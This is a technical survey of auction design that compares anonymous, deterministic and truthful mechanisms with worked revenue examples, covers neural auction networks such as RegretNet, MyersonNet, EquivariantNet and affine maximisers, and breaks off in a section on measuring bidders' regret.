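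Let $t(s)$ be the price a bidder faces when the rival bids $s$, and call $s$ exceptional if $t(s)$ is below $s$. If $s$ is exceptional, a bidder with a value $v$ between $t(s)$ and $s$ beats a rival with value $s$. Because the bidders are treated alike, a bidder with value $s$ must also lose to a rival with value $v$. So $t(v)$ is at least $s$ and hence above $v$, which means $v$ is not exceptional. Each exceptional value therefore has an interval just below it that contains no other exceptional values. These intervals can't overlap, and a line can contain only countably many non-overlapping intervals. The exceptional values therefore have total probability zero, and apart from them a lower bidder never beats a higher one.

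If both values lie in the pooled interval, the optimal auction must sell, because the ironed virtual value is positive. The higher bidder must win, so a bidder's chance of winning rises with his value across the interval, by the probability of the additional rival values he beats. But ironing requires an optimal auction to keep that chance constant there, so an auction with the other three properties cannot be optimal.

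The proof extends to more bidders by swapping two bidders' names at a time while holding everyone else's bid fixed. It doesn't apply to the deterministic auction for three bidders in the previous section, which isn't anonymous even though it gave each bidder a 1/4 chance of winning whatever their values. That auction stays the same if the names rotate, so that bidder 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1, but swapping only bidders 2 and 3 changes who wins.

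Regular distributions avoid the conflict because they have no pooled intervals. The proof also shows how to find the best deterministic, anonymous and DSIC auction. Since the lower bidder never wins, the seller can choose, for each possible rival bid $s$, the price $t\ge s$ that maximises $t$ times the chance that a bidder's value is at least $t$. For a regular distribution, that price is the larger of $s$ and Myerson's reserve. This is the second-price auction with a reserve, which is optimal. A pooled interval with a negative ironed value causes no conflict either, because the optimal auction does not sell to bidders with values in it.

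Two auctions are "strategically analogous" if relabelling bids and values turns one into the other. Feffer and Tokarski find that a single family of such auctions can earn the maximum revenue from identical bidders with any regular value distribution, but not with every irregular one.

### Giving up one of the four

A seller with a pooled interval can keep any three of the four properties. To compare what each choice gives up without having to handle exact ties, suppose each value in the running example varies slightly, so that a "4" is equally likely to be any amount between 4 and 4.01, and similarly for 5 and 8. The optimal revenue is still about 5, and the 4s and 5s still form one pool.

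| Property given up | How ties in the pool are settled | Revenue | Largest gain from a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Bidder 1 always wins | 5 | 0 |
| Determinism | A fair coin | 5 | 0 |
| Optimal revenue | The higher bidder wins or nobody does | 4.61 | 0 |
| DSIC, keeping BIC | Ranks on a circle, as described below | 5 | 2 |

The third row uses the recipe from the proof. A bidder usually faces the rival's bid as the price, but the seller asks for 5 if that bid is in the top quarter of the 4s, and for 8 if it is in the top three-fifths of the 5s. The item then sometimes stays unsold, for instance when both bidders have values near the top of the 4s. In exchange, bidders with higher values pay more. A plain second-price auction would earn 4.44. Once exact ties are removed, the clash reduces revenue by about 8% in this example, not 30%.

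The fourth row settles ties with the bids themselves. Let $s$ and $t$ now be the two bidders' ranks within the pool, each between 0 and 1. Bidder 1 wins when

$$(s-t) \bmod 1 < \tfrac12.$$

If the ranks are arranged around a clock face, a bidder beats any rival who is less than half a turn behind. Half of the clock face is always behind a bidder, so every bidder in the pool has an even chance against a rival in the pool, as with the coin. The average payments can therefore stay the same, which keeps revenue the same. Swapping the bids swaps the winner, except when the ranks are equal or exactly half a turn apart, and those cases have probability zero. The rule from the previous section that compared quarters was also deterministic and BIC, but it gave bidder 1 the item whenever both bidders were in the same quarter.

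A bidder who knows the rival's rank can exploit the clock. At rank 0.9 against a rival at 0.2, bidder 1 is 0.7 of a turn ahead and loses, but he would win with a lower bid that put him at rank 0.5. A bidder who values the item at 8 has the most to gain. If she bids honestly against a low rival, she wins and pays 6. If she instead chooses a low bid that is certain to beat that rival, she pays 4 and gains 2.

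Anyone who trains a network that treats bidders alike by construction, such as EquivariantNet, faces the same choice. On a distribution with a valuable pool, such a network can earn the optimal revenue only if it uses lotteries or leaves bidders a reason to lie.

### Bidders who differ

Requiring anonymity can also reduce the seller's revenue when the bidders' distributions differ. Deb and Pai quote Riley and Samuelson's 1981 observation that the optimal auction for unlike bidders "violates the principle of buyer anonymity".

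Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and bidder 2's is uniform between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are $2v-1$ and $2v-2$. Myerson's auction therefore holds bidder 2 to a higher standard. A value of 0.9 for bidder 1 beats a value of 1.3 for bidder 2, because the virtual values are 0.8 and 0.6. The seller earns the average of the highest virtual value, counting negative ones as zero. The chance that this amount is at most $x$ is $\frac{1+x}{2}\cdot\frac{2+x}{4}$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 and $\frac{2+x}{4}$ for $x$ between 1 and 2, so revenue is

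$$\int_0^1\left(1-\frac{(1+x)(2+x)}{8}\right)dx+\int_1^2\frac{2-x}{4}\,dx = \frac{25}{48}+\frac{6}{48}=\frac{31}{48}\approx 0.646.$$

An anonymous second-price auction must use the same reserve $r$ for both bidders. Revenue changes with the reserve at the rate $\frac32r-2r^2$, so it peaks at $r=3/4$, between the reserves of 1/2 and 1 that Myerson's auction would set for the two bidders separately. The seller then earns 0.557, about 14% less than the optimum.

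### What the other bids reveal

An anonymous auction ignores bidders' names, but the price it charges a bidder can still depend on what the other bids suggest about who he is. Tzamos and Wilkens give an example with a digital good, which the seller can copy for everyone. She knows that one bidder values it at \$2 and the other at \$1, but she can't set prices by name. Any single price earns at most \$2. She earns the full \$3 by charging \$2 to a bidder whose rival bids \$1, and \$1 to a bidder whose rival bids \$2. This rule is both anonymous and truthful.

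Tzamos and Wilkens prove that in the best anonymous DSIC auction of a digital good, the seller treats the bidders' names as randomly shuffled, uses the other bids to update her beliefs about each bidder's value, and offers the price that maximizes her expected revenue under those beliefs. If the two uniform bidders could each have a copy, a bid above 1 would have to come from bidder 2, so the seller would know that the other bidder was bidder 1 and charge him 1/2. A bid below 1 is twice as likely to come from bidder 1, because his values are spread over half the range. She would then believe with probability 2/3 that the other bidder was bidder 2, and charge that bidder 3/4. This auction earns 0.6875 on average, compared with 0.667 for the best single price and 0.75 if she could use names.

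The hints are perfect if the bidders' possible values do not overlap, and the seller then loses no revenue to anonymity. They can also be nearly useless. Tzamos and Wilkens prove that with $n$ bidders, no anonymous DSIC auction of a digital good can guarantee more than a share on the order of $1/n$ of the optimal revenue. If nobody can be mistaken for more than $k$ bidders with higher-ranked distributions, the seller can secure a share on the order of $1/k$.

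With a single item, bidders also compete with each other, and the hints become harder to use. In the uniform example, a deterministic anonymous auction can't use them at all. The seller can be sure she is facing bidder 1 only when the rival bids above 1, and then bidder 1 can't win, because a lower bidder never beats a higher one, whatever the distributions. Rival bids below 1 all give the same hint, and the best price is then the larger of 3/4 and the rival's bid. The second-price auction with a reserve of 3/4 is therefore the best deterministic, anonymous and DSIC auction for these two bidders.

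The seller can raise revenue to about 0.564 with a lottery, tossing a coin whenever both bids lie between 0.8 and 1.4 and charging the winner 0.8. A bidder above 1.4 who faces a bid in that range wins for certain and pays 1.10, and everything else stays as before. The coin helps in cases such as bids of 0.95 and 1.05, where the higher bid must come from bidder 2 and Myerson's auction would sell to bidder 1. Both distributions are regular, so a seller who may treat the bidders differently by name needs no lottery here. Under anonymity she faces a mixture of the two distributions, which is irregular because, when the rival's bid is below 1, the virtual value falls from 1/2 to 0 as a bidder's value passes 1.

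Chen and Knyazev (2025), in *Optimal Discrimination-free Auctions*, study a second-price auction whose reserve for the highest bidder depends on all the losing bids. They report that the best such auction earns strictly more than one with any fixed reserve when bidders differ, and that no auction with a discrimination-free outcome earns more. If the strong bidder would rarely make a particular losing bid, the highest bidder is probably the strong one, and the seller can raise the reserve. For the two uniform bidders, the best such auction earns no more than the best fixed reserve, because every losing bid is below 1 and gives the same information about which bidder is strong.

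### How much a common price can lose

The simplest anonymous rule is to post one price and sell to anyone who accepts it. For the two uniform bidders, the best price is about 0.816. Somebody accepts it two-thirds of the time, so the seller earns 0.544 on average, which is 84% of the optimum.

*Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* proves that if every bidder's distribution is regular, the best single price earns at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the optimal revenue, however many bidders there are and however much they differ. A second-price auction with that price as its reserve earns at least as much, so the guarantee also applies to it.

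The proof compares the best single price with a relaxed problem in which the seller can earn more than the optimal auction. She can charge bidders different prices and must sell at most one item on average, so she may sometimes sell two. For the uniform bidders, she would charge 1/2 and 1, each bidder would buy half the time, and she would earn 0.75. This relaxed revenue can be arbitrarily close to $e$ times the revenue from the best single price, but the loss relative to the optimal auction may be smaller. In the paper's worst case, the optimal auction earns 2.23 times as much as the best single price and twice as much as the best common reserve.

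With two regular bidders, the optimal auction can earn at most twice as much as a second-price auction with a common reserve. The following example comes close to this limit. Bidder 1's value is always 1, and bidder 2's value is at least $x$ with probability $1/x$, for every $x$ from 1 to 100. A seller who can treat them differently offers the item to bidder 2 for 100, which earns 1 on average, and sells it to bidder 1 for 1 if bidder 2 refuses, which brings her expected total to 1.99. With a common reserve of at most 1, she earns 1. A higher reserve $r$, up to 100, excludes bidder 1 and sells to bidder 2 with probability $1/r$, so it also earns $r\times\frac1r=1$ on average.

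With $n$ bidders and no regularity assumption, the optimal auction can earn up to $n$ times as much as a single price. In an example adapted from Tzamos and Wilkens, one bidder values the item at 100 with probability 1/100, a second at 10,000 with probability 1/10,000, and a third at 1,000,000 with probability 1/1,000,000. Otherwise, each values it at zero. Charging each bidder his own high value earns almost 3 in expectation, while no single price earns more than about 1.01.

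### Symmetric rules with unequal results

These losses all depend on the assumption that bidders report their values truthfully whatever the others do. Deb and Pai found that without it, anonymity hardly restricts the seller. She can let bidders bid strategically and use a payment rule that treats every pair of bids the same way, whoever made them.

Tzamos and Wilkens describe the construction as one that introduces virtual values through the bidders' own behaviour. With the two uniform bidders, the auction could choose the highest bidder if that bid is positive, and set payments that make it worthwhile for each bidder to bid his virtual value. It would then choose the same winners as Myerson's auction.

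Treating bidders alike is difficult because the same bid can come from different values. A bid of 0.5 could come from bidder 1 with a value of 0.75 or from bidder 2 with a value of 1.25. Under Myerson's payment formula, bidder 1 should then pay about 0.33 on average and bidder 2 about 0.78, counting both wins and losses. One payment rule can charge both amounts because the two bidders face different rivals. Bidder 1's virtual value is always between −1 and 1, while bidder 2's falls outside that range half the time. The seller can charge 0.78 for a bid of 0.5 when the other bid is inside the range, and pay the bidder 0.125 when it is outside. Bidder 2 then always pays 0.78, while bidder 1 pays 0.78 half the time and receives 0.125 the other half, which averages to a payment of about 0.33.

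The seller earns the full 31/48 with rules that don't identify bidders by name. Yet bidder 1 wins 70% of the time with a value of 0.9, while bidder 2 never wins with that value. The bias can also favor the weaker group. *Symmetric Auctions* (Deb and Pai, 2013) notes that a seller can use the same freedom to carry out affirmative action under neutral rules.

In this version of the method, bidder 1 can lose the auction and still owe 0.78, which violates strict individual rationality. Bidders also need to know a lot about each other to find the right bids. For certain outcomes, according to Deb and Pai, the seller has to choose the auction format at random and announce it before bidding starts.

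The revelation principle would normally let the seller replace this auction with a truthful one that converts each reported value $v$ into a bid, using $2v-1$ for bidder 1 and $2v-2$ for bidder 2. But the conversion depends on which bidder reported the value, so the truthful version would not be anonymous. Considering only truthful auctions can therefore reduce revenue when the rules must be anonymous.

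## Building the requirements into a neural network

A designer can impose a requirement on a network by choosing an architecture that cannot violate it, or by penalising violations during training. Restricting the architecture guarantees that the requirement is met but may exclude the best auction, whereas a penalty excludes no auctions but may leave some violations after training. RegretNet uses both methods: its architecture prevents overselling and overcharging, and a penalty discourages lying. Most later designs are modifications of RegretNet or alternatives to it.

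### RegretNet

RegretNet consists of two networks that read the same list of bids. The allocation network computes a score $s_i$ for each bidder and a score $s_0$ for keeping the item, and a softmax function turns the scores into chances of winning:

$$z_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_0}+\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

These chances and the chance of no sale add up to one, so the seller never promises the item twice. With several items, Dütting and colleagues repeat the step for each one.

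The payment network outputs a fraction $\tilde p_i$ between 0 and 1. Bidder $i$ pays $\tilde p_i z_i b_i$ on average, which is that fraction of the reported value of what she wins. An honest bidder's expected payment therefore never exceeds the expected value of what she wins, and if only winners pay, she never loses money.

In the running example, two bidders have values of 4, 5 or 8 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The optimal auction that uses a coin flip gives two low bidders (4 or 5) an even chance and charges each of them 2 on average. RegretNet can represent this with payment fractions of 1 for a bid of 4 and 0.8 for a bid of 5. A bidder with an 8 who faces a low bid should win for certain and pay 6, a fraction of 0.75. A softmax can bring the chance of winning as close to 1 as necessary, but cannot make it exactly 1.

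Training handles truthfulness by minimising

$$-\text{revenue}+\sum_i\lambda_i R_i+\frac{\rho}{2}\Bigl(\sum_i R_i\Bigr)^2,$$

where $R_i$ is bidder $i$'s average regret over a batch of value lists. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ works as a price on regret. Suppose the network charges 6.10 instead of 6 to a bidder with an 8 who faces a low bid. Revenue rises by 0.0375, and the two bidders' average regrets also rise by 0.0375 in total. Ignoring the small quadratic term, training favours this overcharge as long as the multipliers are below 1 and corrects it once they are above 1. After every 100 batches, the algorithm raises each multiplier by $\rho$ times the regret that remains. Training therefore concentrates on revenue at the start and on regret later.

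RegretNet allows lotteries, can treat bidders differently and doesn't guarantee that a higher bid wins more often. Without these constraints, it can approximate almost any auction. With two bidders, two items and values uniform between 0 and 1, it earned 0.878 in 2019 with average regret below 0.001, while the best auctions from two exactly truthful families earned 0.860 and 0.862. It was also faster than the older approach of solving a linear program. With two bidders and three items, RegretNet took about nine hours and never charged honest bidders more than their items were worth to them. The linear program took 69 hours even with each value rounded to one of five levels, and the rounding made it overcharge some honest bidders.

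### MyersonNet

For a single item, Dütting and colleagues also built a network that cannot be untruthful. MyersonNet learns a function $\varphi_i$ for each bidder that plays the part of the virtual value:

$$\varphi_i(b)=\min_k\max_j\bigl(e^{\alpha_{kj}}b+\beta_{kj}\bigr).$$

Every line inside the brackets slopes upwards, so the function rises with the bid and the designer can invert it directly. The bidder with the highest transformed bid wins if it is above zero. The winner pays the bid at which his own function equals the highest rival transformed bid or zero, whichever is larger. This is the lowest bid that would still have won, so the auction is DSIC and individually rational whatever the trained parameters are, and training needs no regret penalty.

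For example, the two bidders in the previous section have values that are uniform between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 2, so their ideal functions are $2b-1$ and $2b-2$. If bidder 1 bids 0.9 and bidder 2 bids 1.3, bidder 1 wins because bidder 2's score is only 0.6. Bidder 1 pays 0.8, the bid that would give him the same score as bidder 2.

Dütting and colleagues trained MyersonNet on only 1,000 value lists per setting and came close to the optimum each time:

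| Bidders | Second-price auction | MyersonNet | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Five, bidder $i$ uniform from 0 to $i$ | 2.025 | 2.305 | 2.314 |
| Three, irregular | 2.210 | 2.355 | 2.368 |

In the irregular case, the optimal auction pools some values, which a strictly increasing function cannot do. MyersonNet can still get arbitrarily close to the optimum by favouring some bidders. In the running example, it can place all of bidder 1's low values just above all of bidder 2's, which reproduces the fixed order that earns 5.

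A designer who wants to treat bidders equally would have to use the same function for all of them. The function and its inverse then cancel out, so the highest bidder wins and pays the larger of the second-highest bid and a common reserve. The result is a second-price auction with a reserve, however long the network is trained. It earns at most 4.44 in the running example. In the irregular setting from the table, where values are uniform from 0 to 3 with probability 3/4 and uniform from 3 to 8 otherwise, it earns at most 2.34, while the optimal auction earns 2.37.

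### EquivariantNet and the permutation test

Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design*, built equal treatment into a network for auctions of several items. Their network, EquivariantNet, relies on a 2012 theorem by Daskalakis and Weinberg. If relabelling the bidders or the items leaves the distribution of values unchanged, at least one optimal auction treats bidders alike and items alike, though other optimal auctions may not. The proof randomly relabels both the bidders and the items.

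EquivariantNet gets its symmetry by using the same few weights for every bidder. With one item, a layer computes

$$y_i=\sigma\bigl(w_1 b_i+w_2\,\bar b+w_3\bigr),$$

where $\bar b$ is the average bid and $\sigma$ is a fixed curve. Swapping two bids leaves the average alone and swaps the two outputs. Layers stacked on top of one another keep this property. With several items, each output also depends on the bidder's average bid across items and on the average of all bids.

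The auction consists of three such networks, which set the chance that each item sells, how that chance is split among the bidders, and the payment fractions. Training still uses RegretNet's penalty, so truthfulness remains approximate. The number of weights doesn't depend on the number of items, so a trained network can be used with a different number of items. A network trained on one bidder and five items also worked well with two to ten items. Networks worked poorly when the number of bidders differed from training, which Rahme and colleagues attribute to the more complex interactions between bidders.

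Rahme and colleagues measured how far RegretNet was from symmetry by relabelling the bidders and items in a list of bids in every possible way, then subtracting the lowest revenue from the highest. This gap is zero for a symmetric auction. With four bidders and five items, each list has $4!\times5!=2{,}880$ versions. Even after training on 500,000 lists, the gap was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, or 3.8% to 15% of the estimated optimal revenue.

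An auction can have a gap without losing revenue, because all the versions are equally likely and the seller earns their average. The fixed-order auction in the running example earns the full 5, yet when one bidder has a value of 8 and the other a low value, it earns 4 if bidder 1 has the higher value and 8 if bidder 2 does. The test also misses some unequal treatment. When both bidders have low values, the fixed-order auction earns 4 either way, so the gap is zero, although bidder 1 always wins. Comparing each bidder's own chance of winning and payment before and after a swap would reveal this.

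The gap becomes a loss if bidders can choose their places in the list. In the fixed-order auction, a bidder with a value of 8 would take first place, and revenue would fall to 4.25. Rahme and colleagues put the loss from the worst ordering at over 8% for RegretNet with six bidders and ten items. They think bidders are unlikely to collude in this way and treat the figure mainly as a sign of unfairness.

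### What symmetry does to regret and generalisation

A designer can also make a trained network symmetric by running it on every relabelling of the bids and averaging the results. Qin, He and colleagues (2022) proved in *Benefits of Permutation-Equivariance in Auction Mechanisms* that when the distribution of values is symmetric, this averaging leaves expected revenue unchanged and never raises expected regret.

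Regret can fall because a bidder has to choose one lie for all the relabellings at once. Suppose that when she is placed first, she would gain 1 by bidding 4 and lose 1 by bidding 5, and that these effects are reversed when she is placed second. Her regret is 1 in either place. If the auction averages over both places after she has bid, neither lie gains her anything. Drawing the places in public before the bidding removes this benefit and gives bidders in a nearly truthful auction more reason to lie, since each can pick the lie that suits her place.

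With five bidders, one item and uniform values, averaging a trained RegretNet cut its regret from 0.000159 to 0.000065 and did not change its revenue of 0.658. With two bidders, regret fell only from 0.000174 to 0.000163. When Qin and colleagues built the averaging into training, revenue with five bidders rose to 0.677 and regret was 0.000132. That revenue is slightly above the truthful maximum of 0.672, which is possible when regret is positive. They reported no error bars, so small differences in revenue between their networks may be due to chance.

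They also proved that a symmetric network needs fewer training examples for the same guarantee on new data. Averaging never moves two auctions further apart, so the symmetric auctions form a smaller set, which leaves less room to fit accidents of the training data. The theorem compares only upper limits on the error, so a particular asymmetric network may still do well. In the experiments, the difference between training and test regret shrank by 11% to 35%. Rahme and colleagues saw a starker contrast when they trained RegretNet and EquivariantNet on just 20 lists, with two bidders and two items. Both networks did well on those lists, but only EquivariantNet did well on new ones.

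Averaging over every relabelling of bidders and items quickly becomes impractical, since five bidders and ten items can be relabelled in more than 435 million ways. Qin and colleagues designed their averaged network only to check the theory. EquivariantNet achieves the same symmetry in a single pass by sharing weights.

### Equal shares and blurred boundaries

A symmetric network must give bidders with equal bids the same chance of winning, because swapping two equal bids leaves its input unchanged. Two tied bidders can therefore each win with probability at most 1/2.

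These networks are also continuous, so a tiny change in the bids causes only a tiny change in the chances of winning. If bidder 1 is almost certain to win at one list of bids and bidder 2 at another, there must be lists in between at which the winner is close to a coin toss or the item is likely to stay unsold. RegretNet is continuous too, but its in-between lists can fall where no bids occur. In the running example, it can imitate the fixed order almost perfectly by switching winners somewhere between 5 and 8, whereas EquivariantNet cannot because ties at 4, 5 and 8 do occur.

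Blurring costs little revenue if it is narrow. Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and when both clear the reserve of 1/2, a softmax with scores of $\kappa$ times their bids sets their chances of winning. When $\kappa$ is 10, a bidder who is ahead by 0.1 wins 73% of the time. With payments from Myerson's formula, the lower bidder's wins reduce the optimal revenue of 0.417 by about 0.009. When $\kappa$ is 100, the reduction is less than 0.0002, because the lower bidder rarely wins unless the bids are nearly tied, and nearly tied bidders have nearly the same virtual value.

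When a distribution has a valuable pool, no auction can be optimal, deterministic, anonymous and DSIC. A continuous symmetric network avoids this conflict by giving up determinism. Inside the pool, the optimum requires randomness, and the coin auction gives bidders with values of 4 and 5 the same chance of winning. Outside the pool, the network's random allocation only approximates a sharp boundary, which a designer could restore afterwards by rounding the outputs to 0 or 1. Rounding inside the pool as well brings the conflict back. The outputs there may be 0.501 and 0.499, and rounding would let that meaningless difference decide who wins.

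### Turning the largest output into a winner

The simplest way to remove the lottery is to give the item to the bidder with the largest softmax output. But the network computed its payments for the lottery's probabilities, so they no longer match the allocation.

Suppose a network has learned the coin auction for the running example exactly, and the designer then gives ties to bidder 1 but keeps the payment fractions. When both bids are low, bidder 1 now always wins and pays 4. If he bids 8 against a low bid, he still pays 6. With a value of 8, he therefore gains 4 by bidding low and only 2 by bidding honestly, so his regret rises from 0 to 2. This doesn't show up in the revenue figure, which assumes honest bids and is still exactly 5. In practice bidder 1 would always bid low, and the seller would collect 4.50.

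Keeping the payment amounts instead of the fractions would be worse, because bidder 2 would owe 2 whenever both bids were low, and would never get the item.

The remedy is to charge the winner the lowest bid that would still have won against the same rivals. In this example that restores the prices of the fixed-order auction, so revenue is 5 again and nobody can gain by lying.

Such a price makes the auction truthful only if raising a winning bid never makes it lose. Choosing the largest output can violate this condition even when each bidder's own output always rises with the bid. Suppose the network outputs probabilities of 0.40 for bidder 1, 0.35 for bidder 2 and 0.25 for leaving the item unsold, so bidder 1 wins. He then raises his bid, and the outputs become 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50. His output has risen, but he loses because "unsold" now has the largest one.

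Selling only to a bidder whose chance is above 1/2 avoids this problem, since a chance that rises with the bid stays above 1/2 once it has passed it. But the item then goes unsold whenever no bidder's chance is above 1/2, including every tie in the coin auction. MyersonNet doesn't have this difficulty, because a bidder's own bid never changes a rival's score. It trains with a softmax, but the finished auction uses exact winners and recalculates their payments.

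Later networks in the RegretNet line still combine deterministic outcomes with approximate truthfulness. *A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes JEANet, a network from the Chinese company Meituan for advertising slots that a store and a brand can share. Its model requires each slot to go to exactly one advertisement or ordinary search result, but requires DSIC only approximately. A buyer of such a system should ask for the regret of the auction as it runs, after any rounding.

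### Affine maximisers

For several items, a designer can guarantee truthfulness by training an affine maximiser, a type of auction that chooses from a fixed list of possible outcomes. Each bidder $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and each outcome $k$ has a boost $\lambda_k$. If $v_i(k)$ is bidder $i$'s reported value for what he gets in outcome $k$, the auction picks the outcome with the highest score,

$$S(k)=\sum_i w_i v_i(k)+\lambda_k.$$

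To find bidder $i$'s payment, the seller computes the highest score possible with his values set to zero. She then subtracts what the other bidders' values and the boost contribute to the score of the chosen outcome and divides the difference by $w_i$.

A bidder's gain times his weight therefore equals the chosen outcome's score, calculated with his true values, minus an amount his bid cannot affect. He gains most from the outcome with the highest score under his true values, and an honest bid makes the auction choose it. This holds for any positive weights and any boosts, so training can adjust them freely. The auction is also individually rational, since counting a bidder's values never lowers the best score.

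The running example shows how much this approach can earn without a lottery. Bidder 1 gets a weight of 0.1 and a boost of 7.2 for winning, bidder 2 gets a weight of 1 and no boost, and "no sale" gets a boost of 7.6. Bidder 1's values of 4, 5 and 8 then score 7.6, 7.7 and 8, while bidder 2's score 4, 5 and 8. If ties go to bidder 1, he wins unless bidder 2 alone has an 8. He pays 4 when bidder 2 bids 4 or 5, and 8 when both bid 8. Bidder 2 pays 7.6 or 7.7 when she wins. By again favouring one bidder, the seller earns 4.93 on average, and she can get as close to 5 as she likes with a smaller weight for bidder 1.

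In *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022) use training to set the possible outcomes as well, including lotteries. With one bidder, such an auction is a menu of lotteries with prices, which Dütting and colleagues had already trained under the name RochetNet. During training, a softmax over the outcomes replaces the exact choice of the best one. The finished auction uses the exact maximum and the exact payment formula, so the smoothing causes no regret.

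On a distribution designed to favor lotteries, with two bidders who each wanted only one of four items, average revenue was 2.06 with lotteries and 0.84 without. The worst of eight runs with lotteries earned more than the best run without them. With two items and uniform values, the trained auction could offer lotteries but used none.

Duan and colleagues excluded lotteries. Three bidders and ten items still allow $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic outcomes, too many to learn a separate boost for each. Their OD-VVCA learns a boost for each pairing of a bidder with a bundle of items, which requires only 3,072 boosts, and adds up the boosts for the pairings in an outcome to get that outcome's boost.

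Training is difficult because a small change in a boost can change the winner and make revenue jump. Duan and colleagues split revenue into a part that varies continuously, which they improve in the usual way, and a part that jumps, which is the total value of the chosen outcome to the bidders. They smooth the jumps by averaging over small random changes to the weights and boosts. This lets them train the same auction that they later run, so nothing needs rounding. The drawback is that the method requires an exact search for the best outcome, and the search time triples with each additional item.

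With values uniform between 0 and 1, the average revenues were as follows:

| Design | Two bidders, two items | Three bidders, ten items | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's auction for each item | 0.833 | 5.31 | 0 |
| Affine maximiser with lotteries | 0.868 | 5.35 | 0 |
| OD-VVCA | 0.828 | 5.82 | 0 |
| RegretNet | 0.878 | 5.54 | Up to 0.002 |

These figures depend on the training as much as on the type of auction. In the larger setting, OD-VVCA earned 5% more than RegretNet even though it allowed no regret, so RegretNet's training had failed to find a better auction that the network could have approximated. In the smaller setting, OD-VVCA earned less than Myerson's auction run separately for each item, although it can reproduce that auction exactly with equal weights and a boost of −1/2 for every item sold.

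### Auctions that affine maximisers cannot express

With a single item and no lotteries, an affine maximiser ranks bidders by $w_i v_i$ plus a constant. It can match Myerson's optimal auction when virtual values are straight-line functions of value, as they are for uniform distributions, but generally not when bidders have different distributions and their virtual values are curved.

Equal treatment is a harder obstacle, because no anonymous affine maximiser earns 5 in the running example, even with lotteries. Any anonymous DSIC auction that earns 5 must match the coin auction. In an affine maximiser, the winning score equals bidder 1's weighted gain plus a term that depends only on bidder 2's bid, and the same is true with the bidders swapped.

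If bidder 2's value in the coin auction rises from 4 to 5, bidder 1's gain stays at 0 when his value is 4 and at 2 when it is 8. The winning score must therefore change by the same amount in both cases. But bidder 2's gain rises by 1/2 when bidder 1's value is 4 and stays at 0 when it is 8, so the score must rise by $w_2/2$ in the first case and stay the same in the second, which contradicts the equal change.

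Correlated values cause larger losses. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment*, consider two bidders whose values always add up to 1, each uniform between 0 and 1. The optimal auction offers each bidder a price of 1 minus the rival's bid and earns 3/4, the average of the higher value. That price falls as the rival's bid rises, whereas a bidder's price in a deterministic affine maximiser can only rise or stay the same. A second-price auction with the best reserve, for instance, earns only 1/2. For other correlated distributions, Sun and colleagues prove that the best deterministic affine maximiser earns an arbitrarily small share of the optimum, and that adding lotteries never fully closes the gap.

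Their solution, CA-AMA, adds a charge that depends only on the other bids. In the example, the seller could run a second-price auction and, when one bidder bids $v < 1/2$, charge the other an extra $1-2v$. A bidder with a value of 0.7 who faces a bid of 0.3 then pays 0.3 + 0.4, her full value. Her bid does not affect the extra charge, so the auction is still DSIC.

However, she may lose money by taking part. If the correlation is slightly looser than the seller believes and her value is really 0.65, she loses 0.05 by bidding honestly. Sun and colleagues therefore penalise such losses during training and describe an adjustment after training that rules them out. CA-AMA guarantees truthfulness but only encourages individual rationality, the reverse of RegretNet. Sun and colleagues also prove that, with one item and independent values, the extra charge cannot raise the revenue of the best deterministic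 affine maximiser.

Other designs go beyond affine maximisers without these charges. GemNet, for example, learns a menu of prices for each bidder that her own bid cannot affect, but its prices must be adjusted after training so that the bidders' choices never oversell an item.

The table compares the designs on the four requirements:

| Design | DSIC | Deterministic | Anonymous | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
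| RegretNet | Encouraged by a penalty | No | No | Can approximate any auction, but training may miss the best |
| MyersonNet | Guaranteed, for one item | Yes | Only with one shared function, which leaves a second-price auction with a reserve | Close to optimal for one item with independent values |
| EquivariantNet | Encouraged by a penalty | No | Guaranteed | Can approximate the best symmetric auction |
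| Affine maximiser with lotteries | Guaranteed | Only if training settles on outcomes without lotteries | Only if weights, boosts and outcomes are symmetric | Can fall short of the optimum, especially with correlated values |
| OD-VVCA | Guaranteed | Yes | Only with equal weights and boosts, and not at exact ties | Strong with many items, but limited like other affine maximisers |
| CA-AMA | Guaranteed | Only if its outcomes exclude lotteries | Only if its outcomes and charges are symmetric | Higher with correlated values, but honest bidders may lose money |

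## Measuring how much a bidder can gain by lying

RegretNet and EquivariantNet only discourage lying during training, so anyone using one has to measure how much a bidder can still gain by lying. This is easy in the running example, where each bidder has a value of 4, 5 or 8, because a tester can try both possible lies for every value and every rival bid. With ten items and 1,000 possible bids on each, a bidder has $10^{30}$ possible combinations of bids, too many for any computer to try. Testers therefore search for profitable lies and report the gain from the best ones they find.

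### The usual search

The tester first draws a large number of value lists, often 10,000. For each list and each bidder, the search then runs as follows:

1. Keep the other bidders' bids honest.
2. Draw $L$ false bids at random as starting points.
3. Improve each one by $R$ steps of gradient ascent. Each step works out how a small change in the bid would affect the bidder's gain and moves the bid in the direction that raises it: $b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma\,\nabla_{b_i} u_i(v_i; b_i, v_{-i})$, where $\gamma$ sets the step size.
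4. Keep the most profitable final bid and subtract what the bidder would gain by being honest.

The reported regret is the average of these gains. For the lists tested, it is a lower bound on the true regret, because the bidder could submit any bid the search tries, but gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum and miss a better bid.

Suppose a network for the running example slightly overcharges a bidder whose value is 8 when she faces a low bid, and also accepts bids between 5 and 8. She gains 1.90 by bidding 8, 2 by bidding 5, and 1.40 by bidding 6.50. A search that starts at 7 moves up towards 8 and finds no profitable lie. A search that starts at 5.50 moves down to 5 and finds the regret of 0.10.

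The step size $\gamma$ also matters. If $\gamma$ is 0.001 and the gain rises by 0.5 per unit of bid, 100 steps move the bid by only 0.05. Larger steps move it further but can jump over a narrow peak. Training can make the search more likely to miss profitable lies. A network penalised for the lies that one search finds can lower the penalty either by making lies unprofitable or by making them harder for that search to find.

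### Four networks and four searches

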